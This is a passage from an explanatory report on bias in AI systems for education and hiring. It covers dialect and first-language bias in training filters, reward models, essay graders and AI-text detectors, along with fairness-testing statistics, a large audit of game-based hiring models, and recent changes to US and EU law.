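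That experiment didn't examine who wrote the pages. The clearest recent evidence about a group concerns African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar that many Black Americans speak. For example, "he at home" can mean "he is at home". *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) used software to look for it in 12 collections of training text and, for comparison, in FineWeb-Edu, a version of FineWeb filtered for educational content. The software detected it in about 0.03% of FineWeb's documents but only 0.0009% of FineWeb-Edu's. The paper's document counts imply that the filter kept about one document in 27 overall, but only about one in 900 of those in African American Language.

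The true difference is probably smaller. Native speakers checked a sample of texts that the software had flagged in another collection and found features of the dialect in fewer than half. Many of the rest were lists of search terms and rappers' names, which an educational filter should remove.

Deas and colleagues also tested 16 filters, and 13 were more likely to remove African American Language than mainstream American English. Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as an example of good text, so avoiding Wikipedia would not solve the problem. Within the dialect, most of the filters favored transcripts of ordinary conversation over tweets and song lyrics. But few such transcripts exist online, so Deas and colleagues suspect that the choice of sources matters more than the filter.

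Simply adding more text in the dialect could also make matters worse, because a model could learn a caricature of it. The native speakers thought that 51% of the texts containing the dialect's features were probably not written by one of its speakers. Some were social media advertisements in which companies imitated the dialect.

### Training on people's ratings

Once a model has learned from web text, developers show people pairs of answers to the same question and ask which is better. A second model, called a reward model, learns to predict their choices. Developers then adjust the language model so that the reward model scores its answers higher. If the raters misread or dislike a group's English, the reward model can learn to reproduce their mistakes and bias. Outsiders usually can't check for this because companies publish little about whom they recruit.

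*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 pairs of answers, in mainstream English and in machine translation into African American Language. They picked the better answer 4 percentage points less often after translation, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of the 17. One reward model correctly preferred a refusal when the question was "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" When the question became "What my partner iPhone PIN?", it preferred an answer that gave a number.

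All 17 reward models also scored the mainstream versions higher than the translations. The evidence for this second bias is weaker, because the pattern changed when Mire and colleagues used 2,365 pairs written by people. Six reward models then scored mainstream English higher and 11 scored African American Language higher, some only slightly. The software's translations may have sounded unnatural, in which case their lower scores partly reflected clumsy writing. The test with human-written pairs also had a weakness, because it left out the questions that normally come before the texts.

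Mire and colleagues also found that reward models give higher scores to replies in mainstream English, even when the user writes in African American Language. This isn't necessarily harmful, since Deas and colleagues cite a study in which African American users preferred chatbots that replied in mainstream English. Developers could reasonably aim for a model that interprets the dialect correctly without imitating it.

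### Judging people by their dialect

Ratings seem to have removed open prejudice from language models more successfully than hidden prejudice. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) summarises experiments by Hofmann and colleagues on models including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The models described African Americans fairly favourably when a prompt mentioned race, but judged writers negatively when only their dialect suggested their race.

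The problem persisted in models from 2024. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) used 2,019 tweets in African American Language, each paired with a mainstream English version that had the same intent. Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small model from OpenAI's GPT-4 series rated the tweets from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, such as intelligence, politeness and aggression. The models associated the mainstream versions with the positive traits and the originals with the negative ones.

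The gap grew when the models received both versions together. A test that presents one text at a time could therefore understate the gap that appears when a college asks a model to rank scholarship applications. Naming the dialect widened the gap further, which differs from what Hofmann and colleagues had found when they named race. Kondapally and colleagues then trained Llama to give both versions the same scores. This narrowed the gap for several traits when the model rated tweets separately, but the improvement was inconsistent when it compared them.

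Formality may explain some of the gap, since a paid worker who rewrites a tweet in standard English may also make it more polished. The three models are much weaker than the strongest models of late 2026, so the experiment can't show whether the newer models still have the bias.

### Essay scoring before language models

The first automated essay-scoring system for high-stakes exams was e-rater, which dates from the 1990s, according to *Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification* (Wilkens, Cardon and colleagues, 2026). E-rater measures features of the text and was developed for the GMAT, a business-school admissions test. TOEFL and the GRE, an American exam for graduate school, later used it alongside human raters.

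According to Baker and Hawn's review, e-rater's differences from human graders changed between studies. In 2009, Bridgeman and colleagues found that it was more generous than human graders to Asian American and Hispanic 11th-graders, relative to their white and Black classmates. In a 2012 study of GRE essays, they did not find that pattern, but e-rater gave Black test-takers lower scores than human graders did. Both the exam and the students were different, so it is unclear which difference changed the result. A finding about one scoring system on one exam is therefore weak evidence about other systems or exams.

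### TOEFL essays and first language

The largest recent test of a language model as a grader covers all 12,100 essays in a public TOEFL collection from 2006 and 2007, with 1,100 essays from speakers of each of 11 languages. In *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, Gayed (2026) trained Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, on 480 other essays scored by human raters, then used it to grade the collection. The collection gives each essay's score only as a low, medium or high band, and the model put 78% of essays in the right one. All but two of its mistakes were off by a single band.

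Within each band, the model gave higher scores to speakers of some languages than to others. The table shows how many standard deviations each group's scores were, on average, above or below the average for essays in the same band.

| First language | Offset | Essays that human raters placed in the high band | Essays in the 480 used for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | +0.55 | 61% | 26 |
| French | +0.32 | 42% | 23 |
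| Hindi | +0.29 | 58% | 13 |
| Spanish | +0.11 | 42% | 52 |
| Italian | −0.01 | 28% | 5 |
| Turkish | −0.01 | 36% | 9 |
| Telugu | −0.10 | 32% | 7 |
| Chinese | −0.23 | 25% | 83 |
| Arabic | −0.24 | 18% | 30 |
| Japanese | −0.34 | 17% | 50 |
| Korean | −0.34 | 23% | 56 |

Gayed describes this as a gap between European and East Asian languages. On the exam's five-point scale, native speakers of European languages scored 0.21 points higher than native speakers of East Asian languages in the low band, 0.33 higher in the medium band and 0.30 higher in the high band. Of the essays that human raters had judged low, the model rated 51% as medium when the writer's first language was European and 34% when it was East Asian. The regional description is only approximate, though, because Hindi speakers did better than Spanish speakers and Italian speakers were average.

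A shortage of training essays doesn't explain the offsets. Korean and Spanish speakers had written similar numbers of them, but their offsets were in opposite directions, and Chinese speakers had written the most. The training data could still be the cause. If the Korean speakers' training essays had mostly received low marks, the model could have learned to associate Korean speakers' habits in English with low marks.

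Another model shows part of the same pattern. Gayed reports that Liu, Qi and Lu (2025) tested a version of GPT-3.5 on 880 essays from the same collection, written by speakers of Chinese, French, German and Spanish. The model gave all four groups higher scores than human raters did, and the gap was largest for German speakers, at 0.29 standard deviations.

### Telling proficiency from bias

The offsets could appear even if the model graded every essay correctly. The high band contains scores of 4, 4.5 and 5. If most German speakers in that band deserved a 5 and most Japanese speakers deserved a 4, a perfect grader would give the Germans higher scores within the band. For example:

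| True score | German speakers | Japanese speakers |
|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 20 | 60 |
| 4.5 | 40 | 30 |
| 5.0 | 40 | 10 |
| Average score | 4.60 | 4.25 |

This invented example involves no bias, but its difference of 0.35 is slightly larger than the real gap between European and East Asian writers in the high band.

Gayed's figures make this explanation plausible. Languages whose speakers reached the high band more often also tended to have more positive offsets, with a rank correlation of 0.96. Groups that do better overall probably also have more essays near the top of each band.

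But a biased grader could produce the same correlation. Suppose the model recognises signs of a writer's first language and moves each score towards what speakers of that language usually get. A strong essay by a Japanese speaker would lose marks because other Japanese speakers usually write weaker essays. This would be historical bias, like the grade prediction that takes five points off everyone in a group.

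To settle the matter, Gayed suggests that researchers either obtain the original half-point scores from the exam company and compare the groups at each exact score, or have new raters independently mark a sample of the essays.

One extra rater might not be enough. If human scores contain random error, essays with the same human score will still differ in true quality, and the group that is better on average will tend to have the better essays. Under standard assumptions, the gap that an unbiased grader would show at the same human score is

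(1 − *r*) × the difference between the groups' average true scores

Here *r* is the reliability of the human score, the share of its variation within a group that reflects real differences in quality. If the reliability is 0.8 and the groups differ by one point, an unbiased grader would seem to favour the better group by 0.2 points. Averaging nine raters whose errors are independent would raise the reliability to 0.97 and reduce the spurious gap to about 0.03.

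Adding raters can't remove a prejudice they all share. Researchers can detect such a prejudice by changing only the signs of a writer's background, as Isley and colleagues did with gender.

### Writing style and grades

For *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026) wrote correct answers to 60 questions in mathematics, programming and essay writing. They then made three altered versions of each answer, 180 in total: one with grammar errors, one in informal language and one with phrasing typical of non-native speakers. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, an open model from Alibaba, graded them all from 1 to 10. The researchers instructed both models to ignore grammar, style and non-standard English.

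Both models still marked down all three kinds of altered essay. Each effect size is the average penalty divided by how much the penalty varied from essay to essay.

| Change to the essay | Llama: points lost (effect size) | Qwen: points lost (effect size) |
|---|---|---|
| Informal language | 1.90 (4.25) | 1.20 (2.29) |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 (2.30) | 0.90 (2.92) |
| Grammar errors | 0.60 (1.19) | 0.30 (0.64) |

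The effect size of 4.25 means that Llama took nearly the same amount off every informal essay. In mathematics and programming, where answers are easier to check, only one of the 12 comparisons was statistically significant: Qwen took 0.40 points off mathematics answers with non-native phrasing.

These results show that a written instruction to ignore style may not work. Jadhav and colleagues used only 20 essay questions, and they invented the "non-native" phrasing themselves, so real students' writing might have a different effect. They also didn't have teachers grade the altered essays. Teachers might have taken off just as many marks, in which case replacing them with a model would make nobody worse off.

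The experiment also does not prove that the TOEFL offsets were bias, because TOEFL tests English and examiners should take marks off for faulty grammar. A history teacher who wants to know whether students understand the causes of a war has less reason to do so. Whether a grammar penalty is biased depends on what the grade is supposed to measure.

### A French exam with little or no bias

Wilkens and colleagues found much less cause for concern in automated scoring of the TCF, an official French exam taken for purposes such as citizenship and immigration to Canada. They studied eight scoring systems based on CamemBERT, a French language model much smaller than those behind today's chatbots. They trained and tested the systems on 27,683 essays, each with at least two human ratings, and then tested them on 961 more, each rated by 9 to 55 people.

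In both sets as a whole, the scores showed no bias by gender or by the language candidates used most in daily life. A small bias by language appeared among the 791 essays on which the two human raters disagreed by two levels. At worst, a candidate's language accounted for 20% of the variation in the size of one system's errors.

The best system matched the agreed level for 67% of the 961 essays, while two raters picked at random for each essay matched it for 59% and 65%. With so many raters per essay, the agreed level contains little random error, so this was a much better test of bias than one based on the TOEFL bands. But the eight language groups averaged only 120 essays each, so the test could have missed a small bias.

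The French and TOEFL findings are compatible. The French systems were trained on thousands of essays from the exam they would grade, while Gayed's model was trained on 480 essays on two other questions. The researchers also grouped people differently, by everyday language in one case and first language in the other, which may not be the same.

Averages can hide serious errors in individual scores. One French candidate typed "è" instead of "e" throughout an essay, perhaps because of a keyboard fault or poor eyesight. A person could easily read the essay, but the system's score was badly wrong. The exam's organisers now combine automated scoring with human raters.

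### Feedback that depends on who the student is

A grader can infer a student's background from the writing, but teachers sometimes state it when they ask a chatbot for help. *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (Delikoura, Fung and Hui, 2025) reviews several experiments on how this information affects grading. In one, Warr gave ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) identical pieces of writing and varied only the description of the 13- or 14-year-old who had supposedly written them. ChatGPT gave lower scores when the description mentioned a low income or a struggling state school. The order of the requests also affected the scores, which suggests that the model was comparing each student with those earlier in the conversation.

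Language models can also change their comments and explanations depending on how a student is described. Price and colleagues asked ChatGPT to respond to writing about mathematics by students with different racial labels. It tended to present Black students as exceptional but described white and Asian students neutrally. The apparent praise implies that Black students are not normally good at mathematics. Weissburg found that several models adapted teaching material to a student's stated background, with the largest differences for income and disability and the smallest for race and gender.

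Some adaptation is useful. A blind student may need a diagram described in words, but a student from a poor family doesn't need easier algebra for that reason. Teachers can avoid much of the problem by telling the model what a student has already learned and leaving out family income or race, though the student's dialect may still reveal some of that information.

GPT-3.5 is now several generations old, so Warr's result is a poor guide to the size of any bias in current chatbots. A school can easily repeat the experiment with the model it uses by submitting the same essay under different descriptions of the student.

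### Detectors of AI-written text

Some schools also use software to decide whether a student or a chatbot wrote an essay. In 2023, Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors on 91 TOEFL essays that people had written. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged about 61% of them as AI-written, but they rarely made that mistake with essays by American schoolchildren. Engineers had designed many detectors to treat text as more likely to be AI-written when a language model could easily predict each word. People writing in a second language often choose common words and simple phrases, which makes their writing predictable and more likely to be flagged.

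Later work showed that detectors can avoid this fault. In 2024 Jiang and colleagues at Educational Testing Service, which developed e-rater, built detectors using a large sample of GRE essays by native and non-native speakers. The detectors combined predictability with the features e-rater measures. They identified essays by ChatGPT almost perfectly and showed no bias against non-native speakers.

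Both studies used essays from early versions of ChatGPT, and Jiang and colleagues tested detectors made for a single exam, so a school can't predict from either result how a commercial detector will treat its students now. The school could find out by running the detector on essays written under supervision and comparing how often it wrongly flags the work of native and non-native speakers. Even if the detector wrongly flags only 1% of honest work, a college that checks 10,000 honest essays a year will wrongly accuse students of cheating on about 100 of them.

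## Testing the model group by group

A school that compares how often a detector wrongly flags native and non-native speakers is testing for unequal error rates. Engineers can test any predictive model in a similar way, but the result depends on which groups they compare, whose records they use and which rates they think should be equal.

### Setting up the test

Engineers start by choosing the groups, and the obvious ones are those that discrimination law protects, such as groups defined by race, sex or age. Earlier decisions may suggest others. If the team deleted incomplete records, for example, it should check how well the model works for students who changed schools. Combinations of groups matter too, as *Gender Shades* showed for darker-skinned women. But each extra comparison adds another chance of a false alarm, meaning a gap that isn't real. If an engineer makes 20 independent comparisons,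 each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 64%.

The engineers then need to know who belongs to each group. Schools often have this information, but employers usually have to ask applicants, many of whom decline to answer. Some auditors guess race from names or addresses. If two groups are the same size and a random 20% of the guesses are wrong, a real gap of 10 points will look like a gap of 6.

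Engineers should test the model on records that they did not use for training and that come from people like those the model will judge. Suppose a model correctly judges 90% of full-time students and 70% of part-time students. If nine tenths of the test records come from full-time students, its accuracy on the test will be 88%. At a college where half the students are part-time, its accuracy will be 80%.

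Finally, the engineers count the right and wrong predictions for each group, work out the rates and give each one a margin of error.

### How much a result on 44 students can tell

A common formula for the margin of error is

margin of error ≈ 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

Here *p* is the measured rate and *n* is the number of people used to calculate it. If engineers repeated the test on many samples, the true rate would lie within this margin of the measured rate in about 95% of them.

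The university data that Anderson and colleagues used included 44 American Indian students. If a model is right about 35 of them, its measured accuracy is about 80%. The standard error is the square root of 0.8 × 0.2/44, or about 6 percentage points. The true accuracy could plausibly be up to two standard errors higher or lower, anywhere from about 68% to 92%.

| Students tested | Margin of error at 80% accuracy |
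|---|---|
| 10 | 25 points |
| 44 | 12 points |
| 440 | 4 points |
| 4,400 | 1 point |

Error rates are even less certain, because each one is calculated from only part of the group. If 35 of the 44 students graduate, the share of non-graduates wrongly predicted to succeed is based on only nine students. If the model is wrong about two of them, the rate is 22% and the formula gives a margin of 27 points. The range would start below zero, which is impossible, so the formula is unsuitable for such small numbers. An exact method gives a range of about 3% to 60%.

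To find the margin of error for the difference between two groups, an engineer squares each group's margin, adds the squares and takes the square root. If a model is 80% accurate for one group of 440 students and 86% accurate for another, the margin for the difference is about 5 points, so the 6-point gap is probably real. If the first group had only 44 students, the margin would be about 12 points and the same gap could easily be due to chance. With a group that small, finding no significant gap is weak evidence that the model treats the two groups equally.

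### Three fairness criteria

Suppose a model gives each student a risk score and flags those who seem likely to fail. In the formulas below, P(flagged | A) is the probability that the model flags a student from group A.

- **Equal selection rates:** the model flags the same share of each group.
  P(flagged | A) = P(flagged | B)
- **Equal error rates:** among students who succeed, the model wrongly flags the same share of each group. Among students who fail, it misses the same share of each group.
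  P(flagged | succeeds, A) = P(flagged | succeeds, B)
  P(not flagged | fails, A) = P(not flagged | fails, B)
- **Calibration:** students with a given score fail at the rate the score predicts, whichever group they belong to.
  P(fails | score *s*, A) = P(fails | score *s*, B) = *s*

If the model gives only a yes-or-no flag, it has no score to calibrate. The nearest equivalent to calibration is for the same share of flagged students to fail in each group.

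When a system selects people for something they want, such as an interview, American auditors usually report the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. Under the four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign.

### Why a model usually cannot meet every criterion

In *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed that these requirements conflict when groups have different base rates. For a model that flags likely failures, the rates are related by

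share of successful students wrongly flagged = *b*/(1 − *b*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × (1 − *m*)

Here *b* is the base rate (the share of the group that fails), *v* is the share of flagged students who fail, and *m* is the share of failing students the model misses.

Suppose 30% of students in group A and 50% in group B fail. In both groups, 80% of the students the model flags do fail, and the model misses 20% of those who fail. The numbers below are for 1,000 students in each group.

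| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Students who fail | 300 | 500 |
| Failing students whom the model flags | 240 | 400 |
| All flagged students | 300 | 500 |
| Successful students wrongly flagged | 60 | 100 |
| All successful students | 700 | 500 |
| Share of successful students wrongly flagged | 8.6% | 20% |

A successful student in group B is more than twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as one in group A. The model also flags more students overall in group B, 50% compared with 30% in group A. If a college used the flags to reject applicants, it would admit 70% of group A and 50% of group B. The impact ratio would be 0.71, below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8.

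The formula holds whatever algorithm the engineers use. To lower group B's rate of wrong flags to 8.6%, they have to change one of the other figures. If they keep 80% of the group's flags correct, the model will miss 66% of group B's failing students instead of 20%. If they keep the miss rate at 20%, 90% of the group's flags have to be correct, which requires a more accurate model for that group. The engineers could instead raise group A's rate of wrong flags to 20% by wrongly flagging 80 more of its students, but then only 63% of group A's flags would be correct. The conflict disappears if the base rates are equal or the predictions are perfect.

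Chouldechova was responding to a dispute about COMPAS, American software that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants as higher risk. Its maker, Northpointe, replied that the scores predicted reoffending about equally well for both groups. Both claims could be true because the two groups had different recorded rates of reoffending.

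### Choosing a criterion

Since a model usually can't satisfy every criterion, engineers have to decide which matters most for the decision it will inform.

Equal selection rates are the easiest criterion to check because an auditor doesn't need to know people's actual outcomes. This helps when outcomes are missing for rejected applicants, or when staff recorded them unfairly, as in the school's discipline files. But the criterion ignores real differences in need. If a college with the two groups above flagged 40% of each for tutoring, even a perfect model would offer help to 100 students in group A who didn't need it and miss 100 in group B who did. A careless employer could also meet the criterion by choosing well from one group and at random from the other.

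Testing for equal error rates addresses the complaint of a student who would have graduated but lost a place. It would also expose a problem like the one in Wisconsin, where a dropout warning system raised more false alarms about Black and Hispanic students than about white ones. But an auditor needs reliable data on outcomes to measure error rates. To make the rates equal, engineers may also have to use different cut-offs for different groups, so that two students with the same risk are treated differently. In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers from using different cut-offs by race or sex on employment tests.

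Calibration matters most when someone acts on the score itself. An adviser who sees a 40% risk needs it to mean the same thing for every student. But calibration alone is a weak test. A model that gave everyone in group B the group's actual average risk of 50% would be calibrated for that group, but the adviser couldn't use it to identify which students needed help. A calibrated model can also reproduce bias in its training labels.

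For tutoring, a sensible priority is to miss similar shares of the failing students in each group. For admissions, it is more important not to wrongly predict failure more often for one group than for another, provided the college has reliable data on outcomes. Engineers should choose the criterion before they see the results, since they can often find one that a finished model happens to pass.

### A test on 4.2 million job applications

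The largest published test of hiring models in real use relies on selection rates. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4,197,168 applications by 3,372,132 people for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Models from a single vendor, pymetrics, screened all the applications between December 2018 and December 2022. The company supplied the data but could not veto the findings.

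Applicants played 12 or 16 online games designed to measure traits such as planning ability, processing speed and willingness to take risks. To train a model for a position, pymetrics used the game results of at least 50 of the employer's current staff in that role as positive examples and random profiles from its database as negative ones. The random profiles didn't represent people who had done the job badly, so the model learned what distinguished those employees from other players, which isn't necessarily what makes someone good at the job.

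The model gave each applicant a score from 0 to 1, and pymetrics recommended those above 0.5. On average, it did not recommend 41.8% of the applications for a position. Bommasani and colleagues count these applications as rejected, because positions attracted 2,404 applications on average and recruiters were unlikely to read them all.

The vendor tried to remove bias from each model. It also funded a study in which outside researchers found that seven models had been trained with limits on adverse impact. The results for all positions together also looked acceptable. The models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, for an impact ratio of 0.90 (52.5/58.3), which passes the four-fifths rule.

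Bommasani and colleagues then tested each position separately, leaving out those with fewer than 30 applicants who had reported their race. They counted a position as having adverse impact if a group's impact ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was unlikely to be due to chance.

| Applicants | Recommended, all positions together | Impact ratio, all positions together | Positions tested | Positions with adverse impact | After correcting for many tests |
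|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 772 | 17.6% | 10.6% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 883 | 8.5% | 5.3% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 748 | 6.1% | 0.8% |
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 877 | 1.9% | 0.5% |

After the correction, 82 positions had adverse impact against Black applicants. About 31% of Black applicants applied to at least one of these positions, which received 26% of all applications from Black applicants. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a summary by the researchers, mistakenly gives the 26% as a share of applicants. If the models for the affected positions had recommended Black and Asian applicants at the same rate as the most selected group, 11,513 more applications from Black applicants and 29,320 more from Asian applicants would have advanced.

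Adverse impact against Black applicants varied by occupation, appearing in 16.7% of computing and mathematical positions but only 3.1% of sales positions. Few positions met the test for adverse impact against men or women.

The vendor's efforts to remove bias may have fallen short because it checked a model on people who differed from those who later applied. That would be evaluation bias, but the study did not test this explanation.

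### Why the combined result looked better

Combining a model's results for different jobs can hide bias because gaps in opposite directions cancel out. Stanford HAI gives the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs.

| | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Lower rate divided by higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse job | 80 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.75 |
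| Finance job | 40 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.67 |
| Both together | 120 of 200 | 120 of 200 | 1.00 |

Combining the results for several positions can also create a gap that none of them has. Suppose one job accepts 80% of applicants from every group and another accepts 20%. If three quarters of group A's applicants apply for the first job and three quarters of group B's apply for the second, the overall acceptance rates will be 65% for group A and 35% for group B, although neither job favours either group. Testing each position separately avoids both errors and matches American law, which looks at the selection process for each job.

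The drawback is that individual positions have fewer applicants, so the test has to allow for chance. Bommasani and colleagues calculated

*z* = (*s*₁ − *s*₂)/√(*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂))

Here *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the selection rates of the most selected group and the group of interest, *n*₁ and *n*₂ are their numbers of applicants, and *p* is the selection rate for the two groups together. A *z* of at least 1.96 counts as statistically significant.

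Suppose a model recommends 65 of 100 white applicants and 15 of 30 Black applicants. The impact ratio is 0.77, but *z* is only 1.5, so the position does not count as having adverse impact. With ten times as many applicants and the same rates, *z* would be 4.7 and the position would count. The size of the gap also matters. In the combined data, the gap between Black and white applicants is far too large to be due to chance, but the impact ratio is 0.90, which still passes.

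With 772 positions to test, some would probably fail by chance even if no model favoured any group. The researchers so applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which is designed to keep the expected share of false alarms among the flagged positions to at most 5%, or about four of the 82. They note that the uncorrected figure of 17.6% may matter just as much for enforcement, because an agency can investigate a single employer without testing hundreds of others.

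About 60% of applicants had no race recorded, partly because employers could stop pymetrics from asking. The researchers did not guess applicants' race, and they had no names on which to base a guess. Fewer than half of the 1,746 positions had enough data to test for adverse impact against Black applicants, so the researchers believe they undercounted the affected people and positions. The true percentage of positions with adverse impact could be higher or lower than 10.6%, because the untested positions may differ from the tested ones.

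### Rejection by every employer

When many employers use the same vendor, an applicant its models rate poorly may struggle to get an interview anywhere. The vendor reused an applicant's game results for 330 days, and 42 of its models screened applicants for more than one company.

Of the people who applied for four positions, the models rejected 10% from all four. If the models had rejected 41.8% of applicants for each position independently, the figure would have been about 3%. Bommasani and colleagues made a more careful comparison using each position's own rejection rate. They found that, however many positions people applied for, more were rejected from all of them than chance would predict. Of the 522 people who applied for exactly ten positions, 4%, or about 21, were rejected from all ten. Because the group is small, that percentage has a margin of error of nearly 2 points.

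The researchers looked for the same pattern in an earlier experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters, who sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. The number of applicants rejected by every company was close to the number expected by chance. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that having a single vendor may explain the difference. But Kline and colleagues designed their invented applicants to be equally appealing apart from the characteristics under study. Real applicants differ in ability, so even employers who judged them separately would tend to reject some of the same people.

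To see whether the rejected applicants could have succeeded elsewhere, the researchers had pymetrics run 495 models on a random sample of applicants. At least 52 models recommended each of the 939 people with usable results. But nobody applies for every job, so the researchers also simulated people applying only to positions connected through shared applicants to the ones they had originally applied for. These simulated applicants needed 25 applications to bring the chance of rejection by every model below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models' decisions had been independent.

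### What selection rates cannot show

Bommasani and colleagues had no data on how well anyone would have done the job, so they couldn't measure error rates or calibration, or tell whether the models picked good employees. An impact ratio of 0.7 for a position could have come from a poor model, or from a good model and a difference in relevant skills between groups of applicants.

The study can't identify the cause of the gaps either. An employer's choice of staff for the training data could have introduced past hiring bias into a model, and some games might suit certain groups better. Researchers would have to retrain the models with different employees or games to separate these causes. Retraining could also show whether a fairer model would have served the employer equally well, which matters in American law.

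Stanford HAI concludes that the tools "increase racial bias", but the study did not measure what the same employers would have done without them. Kline and colleagues found discrimination against distinctively Black names in 7% of the positions they tested, but they used a different method, so comparing that figure with 10.6% doesn't show that the models were worse than people. The results also come from one vendor's game-based tests and may not apply to software that screens CVs.

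### What US law requires

An American employer can break discrimination law without intending to discriminate. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers disparate impact, which occurs when an apparently neutral practice excludes one group more than another. The employer can defend the practice by showing that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. An applicant can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refuses to adopt. Title VII applies only to employment, so it doesn't cover a college's model that predicts which students will drop out.

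Federal agencies adopted the four-fifths rule in 1978 as part of the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. The rule helps them decide which gaps to examine, so a ratio below 0.8 does not prove that an employer broke the law.

The federal government has largely stopped enforcing the disparate-impact rules. In 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to move away from them. That September, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, announced that it would end disparate-impact investigations, according to a letter from Democrats on the House Education and Workforce Committee.

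On 9 June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the government on the law, told the EEOC that selection procedures such as aptitude tests are "presumptively job-related". In its view, employers can be liable only for irrational or arbitrary practices, and applicants must prove that a specific practice caused the gap between groups and that an equally effective alternative would reduce it. The Justice Department announced that the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact were unconstitutional because they pressured employers to discriminate by race.

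Former agency leaders dispute this. According to the law firm Husch Blackwell, they argue that the Supreme Court has long treated the bans on intentional discrimination and disparate impact as compatible, and that the Justice Department relied on an opinion that only one justice signed. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) points out that the Department's opinion leaves Title VII itself unchanged, and that applicants can still sue under it or under state law.

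Agencies have since begun to withdraw the Guidelines. The Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal hiring, announced that it had removed them from its rules. The change took effect on 31 July and changes little for private employers, according to the law firm NT Lakis. The Labor Department followed with a rule for federal contractors, effective 26 October. The Office of Federal Contract Compliance Programs' *Rescission of Executive Order 11246 Implementing Regulations* lists the department's copy of the Guidelines among the parts affected.

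The EEOC also plans to withdraw its own version. Its agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, effective January 2027, but the agency had not issued one when National Law Review described the plan. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal has gone to the White House for review.

The Guidelines still require employers to keep records. In June 2026 the White House's regulatory office extended approval for that requirement until June 2029, according to DirectEmployers (2026), an employers' association. But on 8 December the EEOC voted to stop requiring large companies to report their workers' race and sex each year (NPR, *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race*, 2026). Those reports covered employees, not rejected applicants, so investigators could not have used them to calculate a hiring model's impact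 ratio, but the reports did help them decide which companies to examine.

These changes leave employers unsure whether to keep testing their hiring tools for disparate impact, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026). An employer that stops testing could still face a private lawsuit, and one that uses race to correct a gap could face a claim of intentional discrimination.

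Software vendors may face lawsuits too. In Mobley v. Workday, Derek Mobley alleges that employers using Workday's screening software rejected him from more than 100 jobs because of his race, age and disability. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let the case proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. In May 2025 the judge allowed applicants aged 40 and over to pursue their age claims together, under a separate age discrimination law. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates.

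New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 requires yearly bias audits of certain automated hiring tools. But Bommasani and colleagues note that the city's guidance appears to let auditors combine data from many employers, which could hide the kind of bias they found. They also cite research showing that the law has had less effect because employers can decide for themselves whether it covers them.

### What the EU AI Act requires

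The EU's AI Act classifies many systems used in hiring and education as high-risk, including those that decide admissions, grade students or monitor exams for cheating. Article 10 requires developers to use training and test data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The data must suit the people the system will be used on, and developers must check the data for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination and take steps to prevent or reduce them.

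These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amended the Act. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). For education and employment systems, the duties now start on 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Garrigues.

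The amendments also make it easier to obtain data for testing. European privacy law restricts the use of sensitive information such as ethnicity, religion and health, which can prevent developers from comparing groups. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reports that the new rules give developers more freedom to use such data to detect and correct bias.

Article 10 sets no numerical limit like the four-fifths rule and does not specify which fairness criterion a model must meet. The Act's list of high-risk uses in education does not name dropout prediction, so whether the Act covers such a model may depend on how the college uses the score. A model used to decide who may enter a course is more clearly covered than one used only to suggest which students an adviser should call.

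## Correcting the data and the model

A test can show that a model treats two groups differently without showing why, but engineers need to know the cause to choose a remedy.

| Remedy | Problem it suits | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Collect more records | The model has learned from too few members of a group | The new records have sound labels and resemble the people the model will judge |
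| Repair or replace the label | Staff recorded the outcome unfairly, or it measures the wrong thing | A better measure exists, or someone can create one |
| Reweight the examples | One group has a lower success rate in the training data | The model should learn as if the groups succeeded equally often |
| Alter the features | Other features reveal a person's group | A person's rank within the group matters more than the raw value |
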